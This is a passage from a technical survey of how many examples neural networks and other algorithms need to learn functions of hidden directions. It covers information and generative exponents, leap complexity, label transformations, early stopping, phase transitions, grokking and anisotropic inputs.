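where f is the network and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The second term doesn't contain the labels, and the first is a correlation.

The limit exists because a single query can distinguish very few candidate directions. In d dimensions there are exponentially many directions with pairwise overlaps of at most about 1/√d. If two directions have overlap m, their targets h_p(u·x) have correlation m^p, which is at most about d^(−p/2) here. Take N such directions and any function φ with average square 1. The squared correlations of φ with the N targets average at most about 1/N + d^(−p/2), so for a typical direction the correlation is at most about d^(−p/4). If the tolerance τ is larger than this, zero is an acceptable answer for almost every direction,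 and the learner needs exponentially many queries. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, and setting this equal to d^(−p/4) gives n = d^(p/2).

The last step is a heuristic, because the theorem lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas sampling errors are random. A more important gap, which Lee and colleagues note, is that training on a fixed data set isn't restricted to correlations. After one step the weights depend on the labels, so f(x) and ∇f(x) on the same examples depend on the labels too.

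### Transforming the labels

A learner that can apply a function T to the labels before correlating them escapes the limit. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y(z² − 1) is 0, so principal Hessian directions find nothing. Now square the labels. From the Gaussian moments E[z²] = 1, E[z⁴] = 3, E[z⁶] = 15 and E[z⁸] = 105,

E[y²z²] = 105 − 6·15 + 9·3 = 42 and E[y²] = 15 − 6·3 + 9 = 6,

so the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36. The matrix E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] is therefore 36uuᵀ, and about d examples are enough to find u. Squaring has lowered the information exponent from 3 to 2.

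Cubing y lowers it further. The average of y³z is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324, so the average of y³x points along u. Sorting the examples by their answers, as in sliced inverse regression, is also a label transformation. For example, keeping only the examples with y above 2 is the same as setting T(y) = 1 for those and 0 for the rest.

Chen and Meka showed in 2020 that every polynomial has a threshold that works. Suppose there is one hidden direction, and let B be a bound on |g| over the interval from −1 to 1, where g is the polynomial. If |y| exceeds B, then |z| must exceed 1, so z² − 1 is positive. With T(y) = 1 when |y| > B and 0 otherwise, the average of T(y)(z² − 1) is positive, so the exponent after the transformation is at most 2. For z³ − 3z, B is 2 and the average is 0.22.

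The full algorithm's count of about d examples leaves out a logarithmic factor that can be large. Bruna and Hsu give it as (log d)^q for a polynomial of degree q, which is about 2,300 for d = 1,000 and q = 4.

The generative exponent k is the lowest information exponent that any transformation T can produce. It can also be defined without T. Let ζ_j(y) be the average of h_j(z) among examples with answer y. Since E[T(y)h_j(z)] = E[T(y)ζ_j(y)], some T gives a signal at degree j exactly when ζ_j isn't identically zero. So k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which this holds, and T = ζ_k gives a signal at degree k. Slice averages estimate ζ₁, and the variances within slices estimate ζ₂.

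Every polynomial link has generative exponent 1 or 2. The exponent is 2 exactly when the polynomial is even, because z and −z then give the same output, so no function of y can be correlated with z.

Transforming the labels doesn't help when there are only two classes. If y takes only the values +1 and −1, any function of y has the form a + by, so it can't have a correlation that y lacks, and the two exponents are equal. Consider a classifier whose label changes at z = −c, 0 and c, with label +1 above c and between −c and 0. If c = √3, the label is the sign of z³ − 3z. The average of yz is then −0.44, so p = k = 1 and the plain average of yx finds u. If c = √(2·log 2), or about 1.18, the average of yz is exactly 0. The average of y(z² − 1) is also 0 because y is an odd function of z, and p = k = 3. Moving two of the boundaries can therefore make u harder to find, even without label noise.

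### Two gradient steps on the same examples

Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss can transform the labels by itself, as Dandi and coauthors argued in 2024. Take a single neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0, with an output weight so small that the error on each example is about −y. After one step of size η on an example (x, y), leaving out constant factors,

w₁ = ησ′(0)·yx.

For the same example, the neuron's input is now w₁·x = ησ′(0)·|x|²·y. Because |x|² is about d, a step size of η = c/d makes this input about cσ′(0)·y, which doesn't shrink as d grows. The second step on the example adds

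η·y·σ′(cσ′(0)y)·x.

The label now appears inside σ′, so the update contains a non-linear function of y. Expanding σ′ in powers of its argument gives

yσ′(0) + c·σ′(0)σ″(0)·y² + ½c²·σ′(0)²σ‴(0)·y³ + …,

all multiplied by ηx. Averaged over many examples, the weights therefore move along a combination of the averages of yx, y²x and y³x. For y = z³ − 3z the first two are zero and the third is 324u, so the neuron turns towards u or −u, provided that σ‴(0) isn't zero.

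Using a new example in the second step would not have this effect. Its input x̃ is almost perpendicular to x, with x̃·x only about √d, so w₁·x̃ is of order 1/√d and depends on the old example's label, not the new one's.

For an even link, every average of the form T(y)x is zero, so the signal comes from the neuron's small random starting weights, as in the averages of T(y)xxᵀw. This signal is proportional to the neuron's current overlap with the hidden direction. The overlap therefore grows by a constant factor with every d or so examples, and weak recovery takes about d·log d examples.

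In 2024, Dandi and coauthors showed that two steps on a batch of about d examples can give weak recovery, but only when the link and activation give the transformed labels exponent 1. Arnaboldi and coauthors obtained weak recovery for polynomial links the same year, from a similar number of examples. Neither result bounds the final error of the trained network.

### Nearly d examples for every polynomial

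Lee and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial link of fixed degree, a two-layer network reaches a squared error of order ε² from about d/ε² or 1/ε⁸ examples, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. The number of neurons grows like 1/ε.

The proof replaces Chen and Meka's threshold with a power of y because the two gradient steps produce powers of y. A large even power works because, like the threshold, it gives nearly all the weight to examples with very large |y|, where z² − 1 is positive. Lee and colleagues show that for each degree q, a single bound on the required power holds for all polynomials of that degree. For polynomials that aren't even, some power lowers the exponent to 1.

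Gradient descent trains the first layer first, taking two steps on each example before moving to a new one. After about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, some neurons have a noticeable overlap with u, and further steps bring that overlap close to 1. A regression then fits the output layer, as in the one-step algorithm.

Unusually, each neuron has its own polynomial activation, a sum of Hermite polynomials with random signs on the coefficients. The signs matter after weak recovery, because all the terms α_jβ_jm^j then affect the slope, and a term with the wrong sign can push the neuron away from u. With random signs, all the relevant terms are positive for some of the neurons, and those neurons are enough. As q grows, their share shrinks exponentially and the constant in the sample count grows exponentially. Choosing the activations requires knowing the degree of the link but nothing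 else about it.

Training the first layer also requires averaging its weights between steps. If the useful term contains y³, its signal is proportional to c³/d and the loss of overlap from rescaling is proportional to c²/d, so smaller steps reduce the signal relative to the loss. Lee and colleagues therefore move the weights only a fraction δ of the way from their old values to their values after the two steps, which multiplies the signal by δ and the loss by δ².

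They also ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They trained a network with 1,024 neurons and σ(z) = max(0, z) on the target z³ − 3z with step size 1/d, and averaged the results over 10 runs. In one version, every step used 8 new examples. In the other, gradient descent took 16,384 steps on one fixed set of n examples. With the fixed set, the test error became low once n was roughly proportional to d. With new examples at every step, the network didn't achieve even weak recovery with on the order of d² examples.

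The failure of single-pass training agrees with the theory, which says that such training needs about d² examples for p = 3, with constants that could be large. The success of repeated training is less direct evidence for the theorem, because the network had standard activations and took thousands of steps on each example instead of two. It shows that the saving in examples doesn't depend on the special activations, but it doesn't show that the saving came from the powers of y in the two-step calculation.

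The theorem disproves a conjecture by Abbe and coauthors that d^(p/2) is the best possible count for gradient descent on the squared loss.

### Links with a generative exponent above 2

A full statistical query can return the average of any function of x and y together, so these queries cover every transformation of the label. Bruna and Hsu report that fast methods using such queries need at least about d^(k/2) examples, or d if that is larger. These methods include gradient descent, spectral methods and methods based on averages. An algorithm based on the partial trace matches the bound.

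The link z²·exp(−z²) has generative exponent 4. Every answer y below the maximum comes from two values of z². For y = 0.2, they are 0.26, with probability 0.68, and 2.54, with probability 0.32. For every y, the probability-weighted average of the two values is exactly 1, the same as the average of z² over all inputs, so knowing y gives no information about the variance of the inputs along u. The averages of z and z³ given y are zero by symmetry, so the first signal is at degree 4. The threshold argument fails here because very large and very small |z| both give answers near 0.

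For such links, Lee and colleagues prove that their method needs about d^(k−1) examples. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) close the remaining gap by training the first layer of a two-layer network on d^(k/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every k.

Changing the loss can transform the labels. When the output weights are tiny, the gradient of a loss ℓ(y − f(x)) is about −ℓ′(y)·σ′(w·x)·x, so choosing the loss amounts to choosing the label transformation T = ℓ′. The absolute error |y − f(x)| gives T(y) = sign(y), and for z³ − 3z the transformed labels have exponent 1, without reusing examples. For general k, one can construct a suitable random loss.

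The method also reduces the noise by a kind of smoothing. At each step, it makes many copies of a neuron and averages their gradients. Each copy's weights are mostly fresh random values, plus the current weights scaled by about d^(−1/4). Because the activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree k, the noise in different copies is nearly uncorrelated, so averaging removes most of it. The overlap then grows by a constant factor per step, so about log d steps are enough.

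In a simulation with z²·exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as the theory predicts for k = 4. But the method is far from ordinary training, because the user has to know k to choose the loss and the activation, and each neuron needs about d^((k+1)/2) copies, or about 30 million for k = 4 and d = 1,000.

The table applies the formulas to d = 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Reused examples" refers to the method of Lee and colleagues, and the last column gives both the statistical-query bound and the count from Chen and colleagues.

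| Link | p | k | Single pass | Smoothing | Reused examples | Best possible with statistical queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 10^6 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier with boundaries at 0 and ±1.18 | 3 | 3 | 10^6 | 32,000 | 10^6 | 32,000 |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^6 |

With unlimited computing time, about 1,000 examples would be enough in every row. Reusing examples doesn't help in the last two rows, where no transformation lowers the exponent.

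Knowing that u is sparse greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If only s of its d entries are non-zero and s is well below √d, Chen and colleagues show that about s^k examples are enough, and they prove a matching lower bound for statistical-query algorithms. For s = 10, d = 10,000 and k = 4, that is about 10,000 examples instead of 10^8.

### Periodic links

The exponents say little about a link such as cos(ωz) with a large frequency ω. Its information exponent is 2, but for ω = 10 the coefficient α₂ is about 10^(−20), and most of the variance is at degrees near ω² = 100. The correlation between two such targets with overlap m is

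½[exp(−ω²(1 − m)) + exp(−ω²(1 + m))].

At m = 0.9 this is about 0.00002, compared with ½ at m = 1. The loss is therefore nearly as flat for a learner that has almost found the direction as for one that starts at random.

If ω grows like √d and the labels have a little noise, probably no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the neuron, even one that isn't limited to statistical queries. Song, Zadik and Bruna proved in 2021 that such an algorithm would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in the grid. Cryptographers base encryption on the belief that no such quantum algorithm exists. The noise is essential, because without it Song, Zadik and Bruna can recover the direction of some periodic neurons in polynomial time from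 d + 1 examples. Their algorithm uses the exact values of the labels, so it isn't a statistical-query method.

The belief about lattices was challenged in 2026 but still stands for the general lattices that matter here. In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed to solve a problem closely tied to lattices. *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) then proved that the algorithm cannot work. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a faster method for certain parameter ranges of a standard encryption problem on general lattices. Its running time is still 2 to a power proportional to n/ln ln n, where n is the size of the secret, and ln ln n is only 1.9 when n = 1,000.

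In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI model Claude, that solves some lattice problems in only slightly more than polynomial time. The algorithm exploits an algebraic structure that designers build into lattices to make encryption efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without that structure, and that Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for relying on those lattices.

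## What changes when there are several hidden directions?

With several hidden directions, gradient descent can find them one after another, because finding one can make the next easier to detect. The number of examples needed then depends on the hardest single step, which can be far easier than finding all the directions at once. Some directions still require enough examples per input variable and a number of training steps that grows with d.

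### How one direction reveals the next

A target with three hidden features could be the product z₁z₂z₃ or a staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new feature. Both depend on the same three directions and have degree 3, so a kernel needs about d³ examples to learn either one.

Consider a single neuron σ(w·x) with w of length 1 and overlaps m₁, m₂ and m₃ with the three directions. Let c_k be the average k-th derivative of σ. Applying Stein's lemma once for each factor gives the neuron's average correlation with each target:

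- product: c₃m₁m₂m₃
- staircase: c₁m₁ + c₂m₁m₂ + c₃m₁m₂m₃

Early in training, gradient descent raises each overlap at a rate proportional to the slope of this correlation. If d = 10,000, every overlap starts near 0.01. For the product, the slope along u₁ is then c₃m₂m₃, or about 0.0001c₃, and the slopes along u₂ and u₃ are equally small. The correlation is therefore almost flat at the start, and all three overlaps have to grow together.

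For the staircase, the slope along u₁ is about c₁ regardless of d, so the neuron first turns towards u₁. The slope along u₂ is about c₂m₁, which rises from 0.01c₂ to 0.5c₂ once m₁ reaches 0.5. When m₂ also reaches 0.5, the slope along u₃, c₃m₁m₂, has risen from 0.0001c₃ to 0.25c₃. The two extra terms make the target easier for the network to learn, even though they give it more to fit.

### Leap complexity

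Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, quantify this with the leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials in the hidden features and add the products one at a time. For each product, they count the total degree of its factors in features that haven't appeared before. The leap complexity is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes it as small as possible.

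The staircase has leap 1, because each term introduces one new feature to the first power. The product z₁z₂z₃ has leap 3, and so does He₃(z₁). With one hidden direction, the leap equals the information exponent. The target He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂) + He₂(z₃) + He₃(z₁)He₈(z₃) has degree 11 but leap 2, because its last term uses only features that the first three terms introduce.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network trained with a new example at every step needs about d^(L−1) examples for a target of leap L, and about d if L is 1 or 2. This table applies the formula to d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms:

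| Target | Leap | Kernel | Single-pass gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 10^9 | 10^6 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ | 2 | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1 | 10^9 | 1,000 |

This definition of leap depends on the choice of axes within the index space. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ appears to have leap 1. In terms of u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it equals √2u₁ + ½He₂(u₁) − ½He₂(u₂). The linear part contains only u₁, and u₂ appears only as a square, so learning u₂ is a step of size 2. With Gaussian inputs no set of axes is special, so Abbe and colleagues use the largest leap over all rotations. Such coincidences are rare, and changing the target to z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂ removes this one. The rotated form then contains a product of the two new features, so the leap is 1 again.

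The proof of the conjectured count covers only some targets. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, the hidden directions lie along coordinate axes, and each product contains all the factors of the previous one plus new ones of total degree at least 2. Training is layer-wise, and an extra step after each update stops the weights from growing too large. The proof needs this step because the output layer is frozen, so the error never shrinks and the first-layer weights keep being pushed along directions the network has already learned. When both layers train together, the error falls soon after the network learns the directions, and the weights stop growing without the extra step.

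### Plateaus and sudden drops

For targets with large leaps, the training error falls in stages. It stays almost constant while the network learns the next group of directions, then drops quickly as the network fits the terms that those directions make learnable. During each plateau the weights are near a saddle of the loss, so theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Abbe and colleagues trained a 300-neuron network on d = 100 input variables, each +1 or −1, with the target z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄. They trained both layers together, using a new example at every step. The successive terms add one, four, four and five new variables. The network learned the terms in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. After the first term, each leap of L new variables therefore took about d^(L−1) steps.

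The proof doesn't fully explain the plateau lengths. With a single step size throughout training, it guarantees only that a leap of size D takes about d^((D+L)/2−1) steps, where L is the largest leap in the target. If L is 4, for example, a leap of 2 would take d² steps instead of d. The proof gives the shorter time if the leaps increase in size and the step size changes between them. In the experiments a constant step size was enough, and nobody has explained why.

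Finding the directions can also be easier than fitting the function. In another of their experiments, on the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ with 50 Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons found the three directions after a few steps but then struggled to fit the terms. A five-layer network fitted them faster. A two-layer network can represent this target easily, so depth seems to help here by making training easier.

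### Adding the found features to the label

The leap describes methods that use the labels only through correlations, so it shares a weakness with the information exponent: transforming the labels can make a hard target easy. For y = z₁z₂z₃, squaring the labels gives

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = 2(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + u₃u₃ᵀ),

because E[z₁⁴ − z₁²] = 2 and the other two factors of y² average to 1. All three directions appear at once, and about d examples are enough to find them. For the staircase, the averages of yx, y²x and y⁴x are u₁, 2u₂ + 2u₃ and 156u₂ + 180u₃. These three vectors span the index space, so with transformed labels the staircase doesn't have to be climbed in order.

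In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) define the counterpart of the leap for such methods. Suppose we have found some of the directions and so know the value of those features for each example. We can treat the pair (y, found features) as an enlarged label and find the lowest degree at which some function of this label correlates with a polynomial in the remaining features. We add the directions that appear at that degree to the found set and repeat until none are left. The generative leap k is the largest degree in this sequence. For one hidden direction, it equals the generative exponent.

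Any algorithm that only computes low-degree polynomials of the data provably needs about d^(k/2) examples, or d if that is larger. Theorists use this class as a stand-in for all fast algorithms that tolerate noise. An existing algorithm needs only about that many examples.

The label sign(z₁z₂z₃) takes only two values, so transforming it doesn't help, and its generative leap is 3. The average of y times the third-order Hermite array of x is a d-by-d-by-d array built from u₁, u₂ and u₃. The partial trace that works for one direction fails here because it produces dot products such as u₂·u₃, which are zero for perpendicular directions. The algorithm instead rearranges the array into a matrix M with d rows and d² columns and looks for the leading eigenvectors of MMᵀ.

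Since M is an average over examples, MMᵀ is a sum over pairs of examples. Pairing each example with itself adds so much noise that this method needs about d^(5/3) examples. Leaving those pairs out reduces the number to about d^(3/2), which for d = 1,000 is about 32,000 examples instead of 100,000. The general algorithm also weights each pair by how similar its two enlarged labels are. In effect, this averages over many label transformations, so the user doesn't have to know which one suits the target.

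Large generative leaps are unusual. Damian, Lee and Bruna prove that k is at most 2 for every polynomial, for every continuous piecewise-linear function (including networks of any depth with σ(z) = max(0, z)), and for classifiers that accept only the points on the correct side of several flat boundaries. They also prove that replacing the features of any noise-free target with almost any linear mixture of them makes k at most 2. So sign(z₁z₂z₃) is hard because its three directions are exactly perpendicular. As with the information exponent, a target close to a hard one can still need many examples.

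The constants in these counts can grow exponentially with the number of directions r. Take y = z₁² + z₂² + sign(z₁z₂z₃). The squares let a learner find the plane of u₁ and u₂ from about d examples. To find u₃, the learner must then cancel the sign of z₁z₂, which requires knowing u₁ and u₂ individually. But z₁² + z₂² stays the same when the axes rotate within the plane, so it can't be used to tell which directions in the plane are u₁ and u₂. In the version with r features, the learner has to find the right rotation in r − 1 dimensions, and Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that this takes at least about d·exp(r) examples.

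### Why training must stop at the right time

The methods that reach these counts are designed for index models. Zhang and colleagues show that an ordinary two-layer network can learn polynomials of several features from nearly d examples if its first layer trains for several steps. With a single step, it needs d² examples.

The weights start out tiny, and the neurons' initial outputs cancel, so the network's output stays close to zero early in training. The gradient of the loss on example i is then a number ℓ_i that depends only on the label y_i. They also choose an activation that behaves like z²/2 near zero, so that its slope at w·x is about w·x. The gradient for a neuron with weights w is therefore proportional to Σ̂w, where

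Σ̂ = (1/n)·(ℓ₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + ℓ_nx_nx_nᵀ).

Σ̂ is a covariance matrix of the inputs in which each example is weighted by a function of its label. With the squared loss, ℓ_i is proportional to y_i, and Σ̂ is the matrix used in principal Hessian directions. Weight decay cancels the old weights, as in the one-step algorithm, so each step replaces w by a multiple of Σ̂w.

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix, which is called power iteration, turns the vector towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With unlimited data, Σ̂ has non-zero eigenvalues only in the hidden directions, but with n examples, noise gives the other directions eigenvalues of about √(d/n).

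Suppose d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, so that the noise eigenvalues are about 0.1, and suppose there are two hidden directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The components of a random weight vector of length 1 then change as follows:

| Steps | Strong direction | Weak direction | Irrelevant directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
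| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 10^(−10) |

After one training step, noise still dominates. After four, both hidden directions stand out from the noise. After ten, the strong component is a thousand times larger than the weak one, so all the neurons point almost exactly along the strong direction, and the output layer would need enormous weights to recover the weak feature. Training therefore has to stop after both directions emerge from the noise but before the strong one dominates.

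Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue among the hidden directions, which is 2 in this example. With T steps, the theorem requires n to exceed about

d^(1+1/T)·κ² + d·log d·T²·κ^(2T).

The first term is the number of examples needed to suppress noise, and it falls as T grows. The second is the number needed to keep the weak direction usable, and it rises with T. For T = 1 the first term is about d², as in the earlier one-step result. The best T is about √(log d/log κ), which increases very slowly with d. With this T, the network learns the polynomial from nearly d examples in nearly d² operations. No method can be much faster, since reading d examples of d numbers each takes d² operations.

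"Nearly d" leaves out factors that grow more slowly than any power of d but can still be very large. At the best T, the number of examples is proportional to d^(1+2√(log κ/log d)), times κ²(log d)². For κ = 2 and d = 10,000, the exponent of d is 1.55, and it falls to 1.1 only when d is about 10^120. "Nearly d" also leaves out the required number of neurons, whose formula contains a factor of more than 10^17 for a quadratic target with the same κ and d. These are sufficient conditions, and training needs much less in practice. In one experiment with two hidden directions, a network of four neurons learned the target x₁² + ½x₂² (rescaled). The smallest α for which d^α examples were enough fell steadily as d increased, as expected if the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d.

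The theorem also requires the matrix Σ̂, with unlimited data, to have a non-zero eigenvalue for every hidden direction. Whether it does depends on the loss. When the target is the sum of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 over two features, the squared loss gives the zero matrix. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its gradient clips large labels, and the clipped labels give a non-zero matrix. Zhang and colleagues trained four neurons on this target with 200, 300 and 500 input variables. With the Huber loss, the best overlap between any neuron and either hidden direction jumped from near 0 to near 1 at about 20 examples per input variable. With the squared loss, it stayed near 0 even at 80. An overlap near 1 shows that the network found at least one of the directions, but not that it found both.

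Neither loss works for the product z₁z₂z₃. Changing the sign of z₁ changes the sign of the label, and both losses treat y and −y symmetrically, so the contributions to Σ̂ cancel. A loss that penalises positive errors more heavily than negative ones would avoid the cancellation.

For some targets, no choice of loss is enough. In the example z₁² + z₂² + sign(z₁z₂z₃), no function of y alone gives a second-order signal for u₃, because that signal appears only once z₁ and z₂ are known. Zhang and colleagues call such targets generative staircases and exclude them, saying it is unclear whether or how their result extends to them. In their scheme, every first-layer step uses the same matrix Σ̂, which doesn't change when the neurons find a direction. In Abbe's scheme, the directions already found change the gradients for the next ones, but it needs many more examples for large leaps. Zhang and colleagues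 also believe, but don't prove, that a network whose layers train together would find the right stopping time by itself.

### Easy and hard directions

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study how many examples per input variable gradient descent needs to find the hidden directions. They let the number of examples n and the number of input variables d grow together, with the ratio n/d fixed. The network trains on the same examples at every step, and only its first layer changes.

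The index space splits into easy and hard directions. Along a hard direction, the feature averages to zero even when we know the answer and the values of all the easy features. For y = z², the direction is hard because z = √y and z = −√y are equally likely. All three directions of z₁z₂z₃ are hard, since changing the signs of two features leaves the product unchanged. All three directions of the staircase are easy. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has an easy direction, z₁ + z₂, and a hard one, z₁ − z₂, because swapping the two features changes the sign of z₁ − z₂ without changing z₁ + z₂ or the answer. Fast algorithms can still learn all these targets, including those with hard directions, from a number of examples proportional to d.

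Dandi and coauthors showed in 2024 that a wide enough network gains a fixed overlap with the easy directions in a constant number of steps, whatever the ratio n/d. Montanari and Wang prove that after any constant number of steps, the weights' overlap with the hard directions still vanishes as d grows. This agrees with the result of Zhang and colleagues, in which the number of steps has to grow with d.

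To leave the saddle, the network needs a direction in which the loss curves downwards. The Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, contains this information. For a single neuron it is

H = (1/n)·(g₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + g_nx_nx_nᵀ),

where g_i depends on the label of example i and on the neuron's current output for it. This is again a weighted covariance matrix, but now the weights also depend on what the network has learned. When n/d is small, all the eigenvectors of H with the lowest eigenvalues are uninformative about the hard directions. Above a certain ratio, a negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector has a fixed overlap with the hard directions. Montanari and Wang derive formulas for this threshold, for a single neuron and for very wide networks. They leave networks with a few neurons as an open problem.

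These results are proved for any number of steps that stays constant as d grows. Montanari and Wang expect, but have not proved, that gradient descent will follow the downward curve and learn the hard directions when n/d is above the threshold, and fail to learn them below it. The proofs don't cover this because an overlap that starts at about 1/√d takes on the order of log d steps to become noticeable, and log d grows with d.

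They tested this step on phase retrieval, y = z² without noise, with a single neuron, the Huber loss and between 1,000 and 4,000 input variables. The best fast method needs more than 0.5 examples per input variable. For a neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth version of max(0, z), the theory puts the threshold at about 6.0. With 4,000 variables, these thresholds are 2,000 and about 24,000 examples. In 60 runs for each setting, the GeLU neuron's success rate rose from almost 0 to almost 1 around the predicted ratio. For an activation that is quadratic near zero, the theory gives a lower threshold, about 3.6, and simulations agreed.

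The network needs twelve times as many examples as the best method because the two use different weights in the covariance matrix. A statistician can set the weights using the function of the labels that best separates signal from noise, but in the network, the activation, the loss and the course of training determine the weights g_i. Starting gradient descent from the best spectral estimate instead of a random point reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about five.

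Training can make the curvature less informative. For the GeLU neuron, the computed threshold is 4.35 at the random starting point, 5.85 after ten steps and about 6.05 in the limit. During these steps the neuron can't learn the hidden direction, so it only fits the particular training examples. In moderate dimensions it may therefore find the direction at a ratio slightly below 6, if it starts learning it before the threshold rises above that ratio.

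### Grokking as the late discovery of a direction

Power and coauthors reported in 2022 that a network can fit its training data long before its test error, the error on new data, suddenly drops. This is called grokking. Montanari and Wang's account of hard directions may explain it. In the first phase, the neuron can lower its training error only by fitting peculiarities of the training examples, so its test error stays high. Meanwhile, its small overlap with the hidden direction grows by a roughly constant factor per step. Once the overlap is large enough, the neuron turns quickly towards the hidden direction and the test error falls.

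They observed this with a GeLU neuron, 5,000 input variables and the target z². The time of the drop depended on the number of examples:

| Examples per input variable | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 5 | The neuron doesn't find the direction |
| 10 | Test error drops after about 300 steps |
| 15 | Drops after about 100 steps |
| 17.5 | Drops after about 80 steps |
| 50 | Drops quickly, with almost no gap between training and test error |

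Close to the threshold of 6, the negative eigenvalue is barely separate from the others, so the overlap grows slowly and the plateau is long. With 50 examples per variable, the neuron can't fit the peculiarities of the data well enough to produce a visible gap.

In the run with 17.5 examples per variable, the training and test losses both settled at about 0.6 after the drop, because a single GeLU neuron can't reproduce z² even when it points in the right direction. So the drop removes the gap between the two losses but leaves the error from the shape of the activation.

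The explanation depends on the unproved step from the curvature to the later course of training. It also predicts grokking only for sample sizes above the threshold but not far above it. Power and coauthors observed grokking on small algorithmic data sets. The inputs there are symbols, so the theorems, which assume Gaussian inputs, don't apply.

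## Do the results hold for realistic inputs and ordinary training?

Most of the sample counts so far assume that the input variables are independent standard Gaussians and that the layers train one after another. In real images, neighbouring pixels are correlated, and some weighted sums of the pixels vary far more than others. Such structure can make the hidden directions much easier to find, but it can also stop plain gradient descent from finding them. Proofs for training both layers together cover only a few target functions.

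### When the hidden directions also vary most

Kernels predict well on some image data, which seems to contradict the d^q bound. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this with inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The target depends on d₀ hidden directions. The inputs have variance r² along these directions and variance 1 along all others. A kernel without a preferred direction then needs about d_eff^ℓ examples to fit a polynomial of degree ℓ, where the effective dimension d_eff is the larger of d₀ and d/r². Up to a factor of two, the same effective dimension governs mean-field Langevin dynamics.

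For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the formula gives these counts for a polynomial of degree 4, without constants:

| Variance r² along the hidden directions | Effective dimension | Examples a kernel needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 10^12 |
| 8 | 128 | about 3 × 10^8 |
| 64 | 16 | about 65,000 |

At r² = 64, the 16 hidden directions together carry as much variance as all the others. The kernel then does as well as it would on the hidden features alone.

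Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the number of neurons a network needs to approximate the target depends on d₀ but not on r². The gap between networks and kernels therefore shrinks as r² grows, and closes when d₀r² reaches d. The proof for networks shows only that good weights exist, not that training finds them. In simulations with the dimensions above, trained networks had a much lower error than the kernel. Their error also rose as r² fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the theory doesn't explain why.

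The same account may apply to images. An image's label depends mostly on its low-frequency part, the broad pattern of light and dark, which also carries most of the variance. On the original images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a two-layer network and the fixed-feature methods had similar accuracy. When Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the high frequencies, which spread the variance more evenly, the fixed-feature methods lost accuracy quickly and the network lost much less. In another test, they replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the directions with the most variance no longer carried information about the label. The kernel methods again lost accuracy much faster than the network, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the network was convolutional.

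These experiments measured accuracy, not weights, so they don't show that the networks' first layers found the informative frequencies.

### How strong one direction must be

A training guarantee does exist for a single hidden direction. *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs with variance 1 + θ along the hidden direction u and variance 1 elsewhere. With a number of examples proportional to d, a kernel can learn a polynomial link of degree q and information exponent p only if θ is at least about d^(1−1/q). A two-layer network succeeds if θ is somewhat above d^(1−1/p), which is never larger than d^(1−1/q) because p is at most q.

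| Link | p | q | θ for a kernel, d = 10,000 | θ for a network, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 3 | 460 | 460 |
| (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z) | 2 | 3 | 460 | 100 |

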